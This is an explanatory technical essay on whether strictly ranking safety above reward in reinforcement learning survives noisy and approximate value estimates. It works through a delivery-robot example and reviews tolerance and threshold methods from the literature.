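# Whether strict priority survives approximate value functions and estimation noise

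## What does it mean to rank safety strictly above reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most agents maximise a single reward, but some designers give the agent two objectives, safety and task reward, and rank safety strictly first. Any difference in safety, however small, then outweighs every difference in reward, and reward decides only between actions that tie on safety. This is called a lexicographic order, after the dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters agree. The rule is easy to apply to true values, but a learning agent has only estimates of them, and estimates almost never tie exactly.

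### States, actions and two kinds of value

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the robot's position, say), a set of actions, and probabilities for what happens next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action; how the agent got there makes no difference. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every state. As the agent follows its policy it collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their total is the return. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

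return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each step involves chance, so the same policy can produce many different returns. The value function V(s) is the average, or expected, return from state s under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. If the agent has the correct Q-values for the best policy, it can achieve the highest possible expected return by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

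With two objectives, each action has two Q-values. For safety, let the reward be −1 when a catastrophe occurs and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and let a catastrophe end the run. The return is then −1 or 0, and the expected return is minus the probability of catastrophe. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, states the decision rule in this form. Write Q₁ for safety and Q₂ for task reward. Action a beats action b exactly when

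Q₁(a) > Q₁(b), or Q₁(a) = Q₁(b) and Q₂(a) > Q₂(b).

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | True collision probability | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 5 |
| B | 0.010 | 9 |
| C | 0.012 | 20 |

A strict-priority robot takes route B. It rules out C because C's 0.012 is higher than the 0.010 for A and B. A and B tie on safety, so the robot chooses between them by reward, and B's 9 is more than A's 5. It would still take B if C's reward were 20 million, because it compares rewards only among the routes that tie for safest.

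The same order applies to whole policies. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it by repeated filtering of the set of all policies. The first filter keeps the policies with the highest expected return on the first objective, the second keeps the best of those on the second objective, and so on for each remaining objective.

### Why a designer might want this order

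The attraction of strict priority is that no gain in reward can justify extra risk. Route C offers 11 more units of reward than B but causes two extra collisions per thousand trips. A designer who combined both objectives into one score would have to decide how much reward justifies a collision, and strict priority avoids that decision. The defenders whom Stefánsson quotes make a practical argument for it. They say that in some high-stakes decisions the probabilities and utilities are too indeterminate for the standard calculation, and a simple rule that puts catastrophe first may give better results. He accepts that it may, but finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of prospects has this structure.

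The better-known alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer sets a limit on risk and the agent maximises reward among the policies that stay within it. Reducing risk further below the limit does not count towards the agent's objective.

The constrained robot's route depends on the limit the designer chooses. With a limit of 0.015 it takes route C, and with 0.010 it takes B, as it would under strict priority. With 0.005 no route qualifies, so the problem has no solution. The strict-priority robot takes B without anyone having to know in advance that 0.010 is the best available. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach, because the designer can encode a safety requirement without knowing beforehand how safe the agent can be in its environment. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates the contrast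 with a path-planning problem. An agent allowed to spend a little time in an unsafe region cuts through it to reach the target sooner, while the lexicographic agent goes round it.

*LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded data, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) requires that permission come before the agent's own value. But Shakerinava and colleagues restrict strict priority to objectives that cannot be traded off, and they concede that such cases may be less common in practice. The delivery example therefore makes sense only if a collision would badly injure someone, rather than just scratch a bumper.

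### The axiom that strict priority breaks

Strict priority also departs from the standard theory of rational choice under risk, at one definite point. Expected utility theory, in the form that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it in the 1940s, begins with an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It places four conditions on them:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good.
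- Transitivity: if it ranks one lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Independence: if the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion, their order does not change.
- Continuity: for any three outcomes, best, middle and worst, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst.

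Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when the agent acts as if it gave each outcome a single number, its utility, and maximised the expected value of that number.

Continuity is the contentious axiom here. It implies that, however bad an outcome is, an agent should accept some small enough chance of it in exchange for even a marginal improvement. Many people think they would accept no chance of death for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a small risk of death. This is good evidence about how people behave but weaker evidence about what rationality requires. Stefánsson argues in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that people do take these risks, perhaps without thinking of the possible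 catastrophe, but it does not follow that refusing them would be irrational. His example of a principle that violates Continuity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which tells decision-makers to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

Strict priority violates Continuity. Consider two deliveries that are certain to be free of collisions, one worth 20 and one worth 9. The robot prefers the 20 to the 9, and the 9 to a collision. A mixture of the delivery worth 20 and a collision is worse than the certain 9 if the chance of collision is above zero, even one in a trillion, and better if it is zero. Continuity requires a probability at which the robot is indifferent between the mixture and the certain 9, but none exists. Shakerinava and colleagues make this strict ranking an axiom, "Safety First", under which any lottery with a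 positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without Continuity. Preferences that satisfy the other three conditions still have an expected-utility representation, but the utilities are vectors (lists of numbers) instead of single numbers. The agent compares them lexicographically, ranking two vectors by the first entry in which they differ. Strict priority therefore keeps three of the theory's four conditions and drops only Continuity.

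In *Decision Processes*, a review of the collection that included Hausner's article, Suppes (1955) notes that Robert Thrall extended Hausner's results to games in which a player maximises one component of utility and then the next. He also notes that Gérard Debreu gave the lexicographic order on the plane as an example of an order that no numerical function can represent. A later paper, *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, derives the vector representation more directly.

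Debreu's example has a short proof. Suppose some function f assigned a single number to every pair (safety, reward) and preserved the order. At each safety level s, f(s, 1) would be greater than f(s, 0), leaving an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different safety levels cannot overlap, because every pair at the safer level outranks every pair at the less safe one. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be at least as many rationals as safety levels. But the safety levels form a continuum and the rationals are countable, so no such f exists. The proof requires that continuum. Shakerinava and colleagues allow that a simpler single reward may suffice in a known and fixed environment, which leaves open how far a large finite weight on safety could replace the strict order.

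### Strict priority over a sequence of decisions

Hausner's theorem covers a single choice between lotteries, and it leaves open how many entries the utility vector has. An agent in a Markov decision process makes many choices, one after another. Shakerinava and colleagues close both gaps. They assume one infinitely bad outcome and keep Continuity for choices among safe outcomes, and from this they derive a vector with exactly two entries. Then they add Memorylessness: past events do not change the agent's preferences about what comes next. Together these assumptions fix how the utility of a run builds up from its steps. If a step that does not end the run brings reward r, then

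u₁(now) = u₁(later)

u₂(now) = (1 + u₁(later)) · r + γ · u₂(later)

where a safe ending has utility (0, 0) and a catastrophe (−1, 0). Since u₁ is minus the probability of catastrophe, the factor 1 + u₁(later) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. The reward for a step therefore counts only in proportion to the chance that no catastrophe follows. A robot that earns 50 and then collides ends up with (−1, 0), the same as a robot that collides at the depot gate. The safety entry passes back through the steps with no discount, so a collision at the end of a long run weighs as much as one at the start.

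Their example is a four-step problem in which leaving certain states carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one starting state, the path to the high rewards is less safe than the alternative, so the best policy gives them up. From another, both directions are equally safe, so the best policy goes for the high rewards. A fixed preference for one side of the map would not produce both choices, so the agent has to track the probability of safety and the expected reward separately.

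In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it takes an action with the highest Q-value in each state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove the same for vectors of Q-values that the agent compares lexicographically. It follows that some optimal policy neither randomises nor depends on where the agent began, and constrained problems guarantee neither property. However, the proof doesn't cover safety, because it assumes that the multiplier on each entry of the later utility is below 1, and in the equations above the multiplier on the safety entry is exactly 1. For tasks that are certain to end, such as a delivery run, the result very probably holds anyway, because Skalse and colleagues accept certain termination as a substitute for discounting in their own convergence theorem.

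### Small changes in safety, large changes in choice

For a learning agent, the most important consequence of giving up Continuity is that the chosen action can change abruptly when a safety value changes by an arbitrarily small amount.

Stefánsson illustrates this with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before its test run in 2008, a few critics argued that it might create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but if their argument had raised the probability of disaster even very slightly, strict priority would have required cancelling the experiment, whatever its benefits. Stefánsson considers this a serious theoretical drawback, though he suspects that defenders of the rule would simply accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that defenders published a reply to his charge of hypersensitivity in 2025. The jump is a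 mathematical property of the rule, so a machine that follows the rule will have it regardless of who is right about the ethics.

A tiny change in collision probability can change the delivery robot's route. If the probability on route B rises from 0.010 to 0.0100001, one extra collision in ten million trips, the robot switches to A and its reward falls from 9 to 5. If B stays at 0.010 and the risk on C falls instead, the robot stays on B when C is at 0.011 or 0.0100001. It switches to C only when C's risk reaches 0.010, and its reward then rises from 9 to 20.

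An agent that maximises a single expected utility also switches abruptly between actions, but the two actions have equal expected utility at the switching point, so a small error there loses it little utility. A strict-priority agent switches where the actions' safety values cross, and their rewards at that point can differ by any amount. A tiny error about safety can therefore make it lose up to the full range of possible reward.

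So far the robot has known the true probabilities. In practice it would have to estimate them from a limited number of trips. Which route would it take using those estimates?

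## Why do learned values almost never tie, and can better estimates fix that?

Suppose the delivery robot has driven each route 10,000 times and estimates each route's collision probability as the share of trips that ended in a collision. If a route's true probability is 0.010, the average count is 100 collisions, but chance typically moves the count by about 10 in either direction. The typical size of the estimate's random error, called its standard error, is therefore about 0.001.

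Suppose the errors on the three routes are independent and normal, each with a standard error of 0.001. If the robot applies strict priority to its estimates with no tolerance, it takes route A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%, and earns about 7.3 on average. With the true values, it would always take B and earn 9.

The rewards don't affect these percentages. If B's reward were 20 million, the robot would still take B only 49% of the time. One route always has a lower estimate than the others, perhaps only in the sixth decimal place, so the first filter removes every other route before the robot compares rewards.

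The same holds for any strict-priority agent. If its estimates never tie on the first objective, the second never affects its choices, and the agent behaves as if safety were its only objective. Noise then determines the choices that the designer meant to leave to reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which proposes an agent that ranks obedience to norms above its task, notes that before training has fully converged, two nearly equivalent actions may have values such as 0.999 and 0.998, and strict selection wrongly discards one of them.

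### Why the probability of a tie is zero

Let D be the estimated safety value of A minus that of B. The true values are equal, so D is the difference between the two estimation errors. If D has a continuous distribution, the probability that it falls in an interval is the area under its density curve over that interval. A tie requires D to be exactly 0, which is an interval of no width, so a tie has probability zero. Values near 0 are the most likely because the true values are equal, but no single value has positive probability. The two errors can be dependent, as long as they do not cancel exactly.

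Computers store numbers with finite precision, so exact ties are possible but very rare. Near 0.01, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about a billionth apart. With the standard errors above, two estimates would be equal about once in four million attempts.

The robot's own estimates are one exception, because they come from collision counts, and two counts can be equal. After 10,000 trips on each route, A and B have the same count about 3% of the time, and only then can reward decide between them. Ties are far more common with little data. After 100 trips on each route, A and B tie 31% of the time, but A and C also tie 29% of the time, although C is less safe. Ties between small counts result mainly from coarse data, and they become rarer as data accumulate. After a million trips on each route, A and B tie about 0.3% of the time.

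Another exception arises when a bad outcome is impossible by construction. The main example in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* is an autonomous taxi with four actions:

| Action | Expected reward | Norm violations (as a negative value) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

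Here strict priority works as intended. The two legal speeds tie at exactly 0, so the taxi chooses between them by reward and drives at 50 km/h. If a program keeps a separate table entry for each action, starts every entry at 0 and never records a violation after driving at a legal speed, both values stay at exactly 0. In a neural network they generally drift, because actions share weights and training on one situation shifts the outputs for others. If the outputs drifted to −0.0004 for 30 km/h and −0.001 for 50 km/h, the taxi would drive at 30 and lose 20 units of reward.

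A designer can also produce ties by clipping values at a threshold. Suppose the robot replaces every estimated collision probability below 0.015 with 0.015. All three routes then almost always tie exactly, and the robot chooses C based on reward, as it did under a risk limit of 0.015.

Such ties are also fragile if the agent clips values inside its learning updates. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) worked out how much error a clipped safety value can tolerate. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of −0.015, their formula gives a margin of 0.00015. If the network underestimates the next state's value by more than that, the update moves the current value below the threshold and breaks the tie. With no discounting, the margin is zero.

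The last exception is that learned values can tie when they are rounded. Skalse and colleagues suggest that an agent could store its Q-values as low-precision numbers, so that values too close to distinguish become equal. If the robot rounds its estimates to three decimal places, A and B tie about 27% of the time, and A and C about 11%. But rounding can also separate nearly identical values, since 0.01049 becomes 0.010 and 0.01051 becomes 0.011.

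### Where the errors come from

The robot's only source of error in this example is the finite number of trips, and even that error may not fade as the robot drives more. Many learning programs move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, called the learning rate, instead of averaging all past outcomes equally. With a learning rate of 0.01, old trips lose their influence and the estimate is never more precise than an average of about 200 trips, so its standard error stays near 0.007 however long the robot drives. For this reason, the convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires learning rates that shrink over time. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) identifies noisy Q-values under a constant learning rate as an obstacle to finding the best policy in Space Traders, a small test problem with random outcomes.

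An agent that makes a sequence of decisions has further sources of error. It usually learns during a run by updating its value estimate for the current state from its own estimate for the next state. This technique is called bootstrapping, and it passes any error in the later estimate to the earlier one. According to *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), bias that spreads this way can make a clearly inferior action look best if the action leads to a region of states with highly biased values.

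Taking a maximum biases estimates upward. The highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, higher than the highest true value, because the agent tends to select an action whose value it has overestimated. The same bias makes the lowest of several risk estimates too low. If two routes both have a collision probability of 0.010 and standard errors of 0.001, the lower of the two estimates averages 0.0094. With ten such routes, the lowest averages 0.0085. A junction with ten equally safe exits would therefore look safer to the agent than a junction with two, even though the junctions are tied. One remedy is Double Q-learning, which Skalse and colleagues adapt to several objectives. The agent keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to select the action and the other to value it, so the error that led it to select an action doesn't also inflate that action's value.

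In large problems the agent can't store a separate value for every state and action. It estimates the values using a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and the parameters may have no setting that reproduces all the true values.

Finally, a Q-value depends on the policy that the agent follows afterwards, and learning changes that policy. Strict priority makes this worse because, in the update rule of Skalse and colleagues, the reward value of an action depends on which later actions survive the safety filter. If the robot is deciding whether to drive to the junction where A and B begin, the reward value of going there is 5 when noise makes A look safer and 9 when it makes B look safer. Each time the order of the two safety estimates flips, the target for the reward estimate one step earlier changes.

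### How accurate the estimates must be

The accuracy an agent needs depends on the action gap, which *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines as the difference in value between the best action and the second best. If every estimate is off by less than half the gap, the best action keeps the highest estimate, because errors can lower its estimate by less than half the gap and can raise any other action's by less than half. Likewise, according to *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026), errors of at most Λ can change a learner's choice only in states where the gap is at most 2Λ.

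Route C's collision probability is 0.002 higher than that of A and B. If every estimate is off by less than 0.001, C's estimate is above 0.011 and the other two are below it, so the robot never takes C. A standard error of 0.001 doesn't guarantee this, because about a third of normally distributed errors are larger than one standard error. With 100 times as many trips, the standard error would be 0.0001, and the robot would almost never confuse C with the safer routes.

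More trips don't help the robot choose between A and B. The gap between them is zero, so half the gap is also zero, and any estimation error is too large to meet the requirement. As the number of trips grows, the robot's choices approach an even split between A and B, and its average reward approaches 7 instead of 9. That is slightly less than it got with poor estimates, because it no longer takes C by mistake.

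For an agent with a single objective, small gaps are a minor problem. A small gap makes the agent more likely to confuse two actions, but the loss from confusing them is also small (*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, 2014). *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* adds that the loss matters mainly when the gap is about as large as the noise and neither is small. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) shows that the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest value error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is zero or more and depends on how the gaps are distributed. When ζ is above zero, halving the error reduces this bound by more than half. This explains why agents with poor value estimates often perform nearly as well as possible.

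Strict priority loses that protection, because a small gap in safety does not limit the loss in reward.

Several convergence results avoid the difficulty by assuming no ties. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability* (2022) assumes that every state has a unique best action, with a positive gap between its value and the next best. Kolomeytsev bounds the share of states whose gap is below u by a constant times a power of u. He notes that if the power is positive and the bound holds down to zero, exact ties have probability zero. With a single objective, these assumptions matter little because two actions tied for best are both optimal.

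Under strict priority, the second objective matters only when actions tie on the first, so it almost never matters when values are learned. The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues requires a tolerance above zero but below the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions, across all states and objectives. Read literally, no tolerance can meet this condition if even one exact tie exists, because the smallest difference is then zero. The theorem would apply only to problems in which safety settles every choice. Skalse and colleagues presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference, because their supplement discusses actions with exactly equal values.

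Bellemare and colleagues instead enlarge the gap by changing the learning update so that inferior actions receive lower values while the value of the best action stays the same. This could help the robot separate C from A. But they require only that the update keep at least one optimal action optimal, while strict priority requires every action that ties for safest to remain in the set.

### How many trips a near-tie needs

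The robot can't settle the matter by accuracy alone, but it could try to test whether two routes tie. Suppose it wants to know whether a second route has the same collision probability as A or a slightly higher one. It drives both routes n times and reports a difference if the observed rates differ by more than half the suspected gap. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist and a 5% chance of missing one that does. Under the normal approximation the number of trips per route is

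n ≈ (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two collision probabilities, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that a normal error exceeds 5% of the time. With p₁ at 0.010 this gives:

| Probability on the second route | Gap | Trips per route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.002 | about 59,000 |
| 0.0102 | 0.0002 | about 5.4 million |
| 0.0100001 | 0.0000001 | about 21 trillion |

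The number of trips needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one tenth as large needs roughly 100 times as many trips. At 1,000 trips a day on each route, the first test takes about two months and the second about 15 years. The third test, for the tiny change that made the robot switch routes under strict priority, takes nearly 59 million years.

Testing for a tie also takes more trips than ranking. If the robot already knew that one route had a probability of 0.010 and the other 0.012, it would need about 15,000 trips per route to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly. The tie test needs four times as many, because its cut-off is halfway between no gap and a gap of 0.002, which halves the margin for error.

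### Why no test works for every gap

The table gives a sample size for each gap, but the robot does not know the gap in advance. It would need one rule that can tell a tie from any gap, however small, and no such rule exists for any finite number of trips.

1. Fix the number of trips per route, n, and take any rule that turns the record of those trips into a verdict of "tie" or "no tie".
2. Compare two possible worlds. In the first, A and B both have a collision probability of 0.010. In the second, A has 0.010 and B has 0.010 + δ.
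3. Simulate the trips on B in both worlds from the same random numbers. For each trip, draw a number between 0 and 1. The trip ends in a collision in the first world if the number is below 0.010, and in the second if it is below 0.010 + δ. Use identical trips on A.
4. The two records differ only if one of the n numbers falls in the strip of width δ, and the chance of that is at most nδ. For 10,000 trips and a δ of one in ten million, it is at most 0.001.
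5. A rule that correctly returns "tie" 95% of the time in the first world therefore returns "tie" at least 94.9% of the time in the second, where the correct verdict is "no tie".

If the robot collects more data, the same problem arises at a smaller δ. Letting the robot decide when to stop collecting data doesn't help either. If it always stops eventually when the routes tie, then it will almost certainly have stopped by some fixed number of trips, and the argument works with that number in place of n. A robot that always kept such mistakes rare would have to keep testing tied routes forever.

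Strict priority requires the robot to select B with certainty when B's true collision probability is 0.010 and never when it is higher. No rule can meet this requirement with a finite amount of data. For a fixed number of trips on each route, the probability that a rule selects B is a polynomial in B's true collision probability. Polynomials are continuous, so the selection probability cannot jump from 1 to 0.

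It does leave two options. If the designer knows that every nonzero gap is at least 0.002, then 59,000 trips per route are enough for each test, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the trips. The other option is to require only that the agent eventually be right. A slowly shrinking tolerance may achieve this, though no one could say when.

### The same problem without noise

Ties would be hard to confirm even without random error. In computable analysis, the study of what programs can do with real numbers, a program works with approximations of a real number. It can get them to any accuracy, each with a guaranteed error bound. If two numbers differ, their error ranges stop overlapping at some accuracy, and the program can then tell them apart. If the numbers are equal, the ranges overlap at every accuracy, so the program can never confirm a tie.

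No program can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, even if it can inspect the code that generates them. For any computer program P, let x be 2 to the power −t if P stops after t steps, and 0 if P never stops. We can approximate x to any accuracy by running P for enough steps. But a method that could decide whether x equals 0 would also decide whether P ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P.

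A robot with a perfect simulator could calculate each collision probability to 50 decimal places, with no sampling error, and still not know whether A and B tie. It could settle the question if it could prove the probabilities equal another way, for example by showing that the two routes are mirror images of each other. Exact ties have to be proved from the structure of the problem, because numerical approximations alone cannot establish them.

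### Errors that more data do not remove

The errors so far have come from estimation noise, which shrinks as the robot collects more trips, at least with a suitable learning rate. Four times as much data halves the standard error. More data does not remove approximation error, because the function that the agent is fitting cannot match the true values.

Suppose the robot predicts collision probability from route length alone, using a straight line. Routes A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 km long, and the robot has unlimited data, divided equally among them. The least-squares line gives 0.0097 for A, 0.0107 for B and 0.0117 for C. The true values for A and B are equal, but the robot now prefers A every time and earns 5 instead of 9. More trips would not fix this, because the error comes from using a straight line.

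Bellemare and colleagues tested a more realistic case, a simulated bicycle that has to stay upright and reach a goal 1 km away. They stored values at the points of a coarse grid and interpolated between them. Each grid cell spanned π/5 in the angle to the goal, while a single time step usually changed that angle by less than π/1000, so most decisions depended on interpolated values. Early in the calculation, the standard update produced policies that circled the goal forever, while policies from the gap-increasing update reached it sooner. Larger gaps made the choice of action less sensitive to the interpolation error but did not remove the error.

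Lasting error also has causes other than a limited function class. Kolomeytsev studies agents that learn a value for each state and use a model to score actions, and he divides the error in each update into six parts: fitting, reuse of past transitions, construction of the learning targets, replay of stored data, action selection and exploration. Exploration adds error because the agent sometimes deliberately tries inferior actions, and their outcomes enter the averages it learns from. In any state where this happens, the learning target differs from the optimal one even with unlimited data and perfect fitting. Li and Czarnecki describe the Q-values that deep networks learn as "empirically very inaccurate" and note that nothing guarantees that they converge to the true values.

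Approximation error can also create ties. If B and C exchange lengths, so that A is 1 km long, C is 2 km and B is 3 km, the best-fitting line is flat, and with unlimited data it gives all three routes a collision probability of about 0.0107. An agent with any tolerance at all would treat them as equally safe and take C for its reward of 20, although C causes two more collisions per thousand trips than either alternative.

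## How do existing algorithms decide that two values are close enough?

Learned values almost never tie, so practical algorithms allow a margin when comparing them. With a tolerance of 0.001, the delivery robot finds the lowest estimated collision probability, keeps every route within 0.001 of it, and takes the one with the highest reward. After 10,000 trips on each route, it takes B about 66% of the time, A 22% and C 11%, compared with B 49%, A 49% and C 2% without a tolerance. After a million trips on each route, the standard error is 0.0001, and the robot with the tolerance takes B almost every time.

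The tolerance works after a million trips because it is well above the noise and well below C's gap of 0.002. After 10,000 trips, no tolerance meets both conditions. To keep A and B together 95% of the time, the robot would need a tolerance of about 0.0028, which is wider than C's gap, so C would also pass more than half the time.

### Good enough, or nearly as good as possible

Some algorithms accept any value that meets a fixed threshold, while others accept any value within a set tolerance of the best available action's value. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with travel times. Needing to arrive within 30 minutes is a threshold, and accepting a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible is a tolerance.

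With a threshold T, two actions count as equal if both have Q-values of at least T. With a tolerance τ, an action passes if its Q-value is no more than τ below the highest one. For the delivery robot with the true collision probabilities, the results are:

| Setting | Routes that pass | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.015 | A, B, C | C |
| Threshold 0.011 | A, B | B |
| Threshold 0.005 | none | B, by strict comparison |
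| Tolerance 0.001 | A, B | B |
| Tolerance 0.003 | A, B, C | C |

If no route meets the threshold, the robot ranks the routes by their unmodified safety values, as it would under strict priority. This is harmless with true values, but with estimates the choice between A and B becomes random again.

A designer who sets a threshold, like one who sets a risk limit, has to know what level of safety is achievable. Suppose winter adds 0.010 to the collision probability of every route. No route then meets a threshold of 0.011, so the robot returns to strict comparison, while a tolerance of 0.001 still separates C from the other two. If better brakes instead lower the probabilities to 0.001 for A and B and 0.003 for C, all three routes meet the threshold. The robot then takes C, which is three times as dangerous as B, whereas the tolerance would still rule C out.

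To set a tolerance, the designer has to know how large the estimation errors are and which gaps in safety matter, but not what level of safety is achievable. A tolerance therefore gives no protection when every option is bad. If the safest route had a collision probability of 0.3 and the tolerance were 0.001, the robot would still take that route, or any route with a probability up to 0.301.

With a tolerance, whether an option passes also depends on which other options are available. Suppose three roads have collision probabilities of 0.0100, 0.0108 and 0.0116, and the tolerance is 0.001. The first two pass and the third fails. If the first road closes, the second becomes the best available, and the third now passes because it is within 0.001 of the second. Being within a tolerance is not transitive: the first and third roads are each within 0.001 of the second, but not of each other. Thresholds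 avoid this problem because they compare each road with the same fixed level.

### Clipping values at a threshold

The earliest of these algorithms uses thresholds. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, replace each Q-value above its threshold with the threshold itself:

clipped Q(s, a) = min(T, Q(s, a))

The agent then applies strict priority to the clipped values, so it chooses by reward among all actions above the safety threshold. Skalse and colleagues describe this algorithm as their own method with a tolerance of zero. That description is accurate about the comparison, which is exact, but omits the clipping.

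The agent also clips values in its learning update. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted, already clipped value of the next state, averages over the possible next states, and clips the result. Small errors can break the resulting ties, and Li and Czarnecki found several other faults in this update.

One fault is that the update clips the later values before averaging them, so a very safe outcome can't fully offset a risky one. For example, a road might lead with equal probability to a district with no collision risk or to one with a risk of 0.03. Its overall risk is 0.015, which just meets a threshold of 0.015. But the update first raises the safe district's risk from 0 to 0.015, which brings the average to 0.0225, and the road fails the threshold.

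Random outcomes cause a similar bias. A learning agent usually sees one outcome at a time and clips each before averaging. On route B, a trip without a collision should count as 0, but the agent clips it to −0.015. A collision still counts as −1. The average is

0.99 × (−0.015) + 0.01 × (−1) = −0.02485

although the true value is −0.010. The same calculation for route C gives −0.02682. All three routes should tie at −0.015, but C now has a lower value than B, so the clipping has failed to produce the tie it was meant to produce.

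Li and Czarnecki therefore learn ordinary, unclipped Q-values and apply a margin only when the agent selects an action. They drop the fixed threshold because it is hard to trust when a neural network's values may be far from the true ones. A margin below the highest learned value adapts to what the network has learned, so an error that shifts every action's value by the same amount does not change which actions pass.

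### A tolerance below the best action

Skalse and colleagues use the same kind of margin. Their selection procedure takes the Q-values for all objectives, listed in order of priority, and works as follows:

1. With a small probability that falls over time, explore: pick any action at random and stop.
2. Otherwise, make every action a candidate.
3. Find the highest Q-value on the first objective among the candidates.
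4. Remove every candidate whose Q-value is more than τ below it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining objective in turn, using only the candidates that are left.
6. Pick at random from the final candidates.

Suppose the robot estimates the collision probabilities of A, B and C at 0.0104, 0.0099 and 0.0121, and τ is 0.001. B has the lowest estimate, so the cut-off is 0.0099 + 0.001 = 0.0109, which eliminates C and keeps A. The robot then compares A and B on reward. A's value of 5 is more than 0.001 below B's 9, so only B remains.

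The example uses the same τ for collision probabilities and for rewards, which makes little sense because they have different units. In their supplement, Skalse and colleagues let the tolerance vary with the objective, the state, the time and the current Q-values. The procedure also applies a tolerance to the last objective, where it serves no purpose in this example. If two routes had rewards of 9 and 9.0005, the robot would choose between them at random. Tercan and Prabhu's selection function instead takes the highest value on the last objective.

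Li and Czarnecki write their tolerance as a negative number and add it to the highest value. They trained a simulated car with a tolerance of 0.2 for both safety and traffic rules, then adjusted the safety tolerance by hand before testing. The car's safety reward was −1 if it collided, or if its time to collision was under three seconds and falling.

Their car had four objectives, in order of priority: valid lane changes, safety, traffic rules, and comfort and speed. It learned only safety and traffic rules, and fixed rules handled the other two. The method can mix learned objectives and fixed rules because each objective passes only a set of acceptable actions to the next. For instance, the lane-change rule removes a change to the left when there is no left lane. This rule needs no tolerance because it doesn't compare estimated values.

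The two methods also explore differently. In step 1 of the procedure above, the agent can pick an action that the safety filter would have removed. Li and Czarnecki's method instead chooses one objective to explore, and the car picks at random from the actions that all higher objectives accept. The car therefore tries only actions that pass the safety filter when it explores traffic rules, but it can try any action that the lane-change rule allows when it explores safety.

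A tolerance also affects what the agent learns. In the version of Q-learning that Skalse and colleagues use, the update for reward is

Q₂(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q₂(s, a) + α · [r₂ + γ₂ · max Q₂(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum covers only actions a′ that pass the safety filter in s′. A wider tolerance lets more actions through, so it can raise the learned reward values. The designer can set one tolerance for this update and another for selecting actions.

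No higher-priority objective restricts the actions in the safety update, so its maximum covers every action. Q₁ is therefore the safety of an agent that takes the given action and is as safe as possible afterwards. But the agent will use its tolerance again at the next decision, so its true risk can be higher than Q₁ indicates. Skalse and colleagues also allow an update called SARSA, which uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, so its safety values reflect the tolerance the agent uses later.

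### Tolerance per decision and tolerance per run

A small margin at each decision can add up over a run. Suppose the robot passes ten junctions, and at each it can take a slow road with no collision risk or a fast road with a risk of 0.010. Taking a fast road and only slow roads afterwards gives a total risk of 0.010, so a tolerance of 0.012 allows the fast road at every junction. The robot takes all ten fast roads, and its chance of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A threshold of 0.015 has the same effect, because each check covers only the risk still ahead.

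Li and Czarnecki point out that the clipping method can accept policies that miss the threshold, even when some policy meets it in every state. These policies can be arbitrarily bad because each check assumes that the agent will choose the safest actions later, which it does not do.

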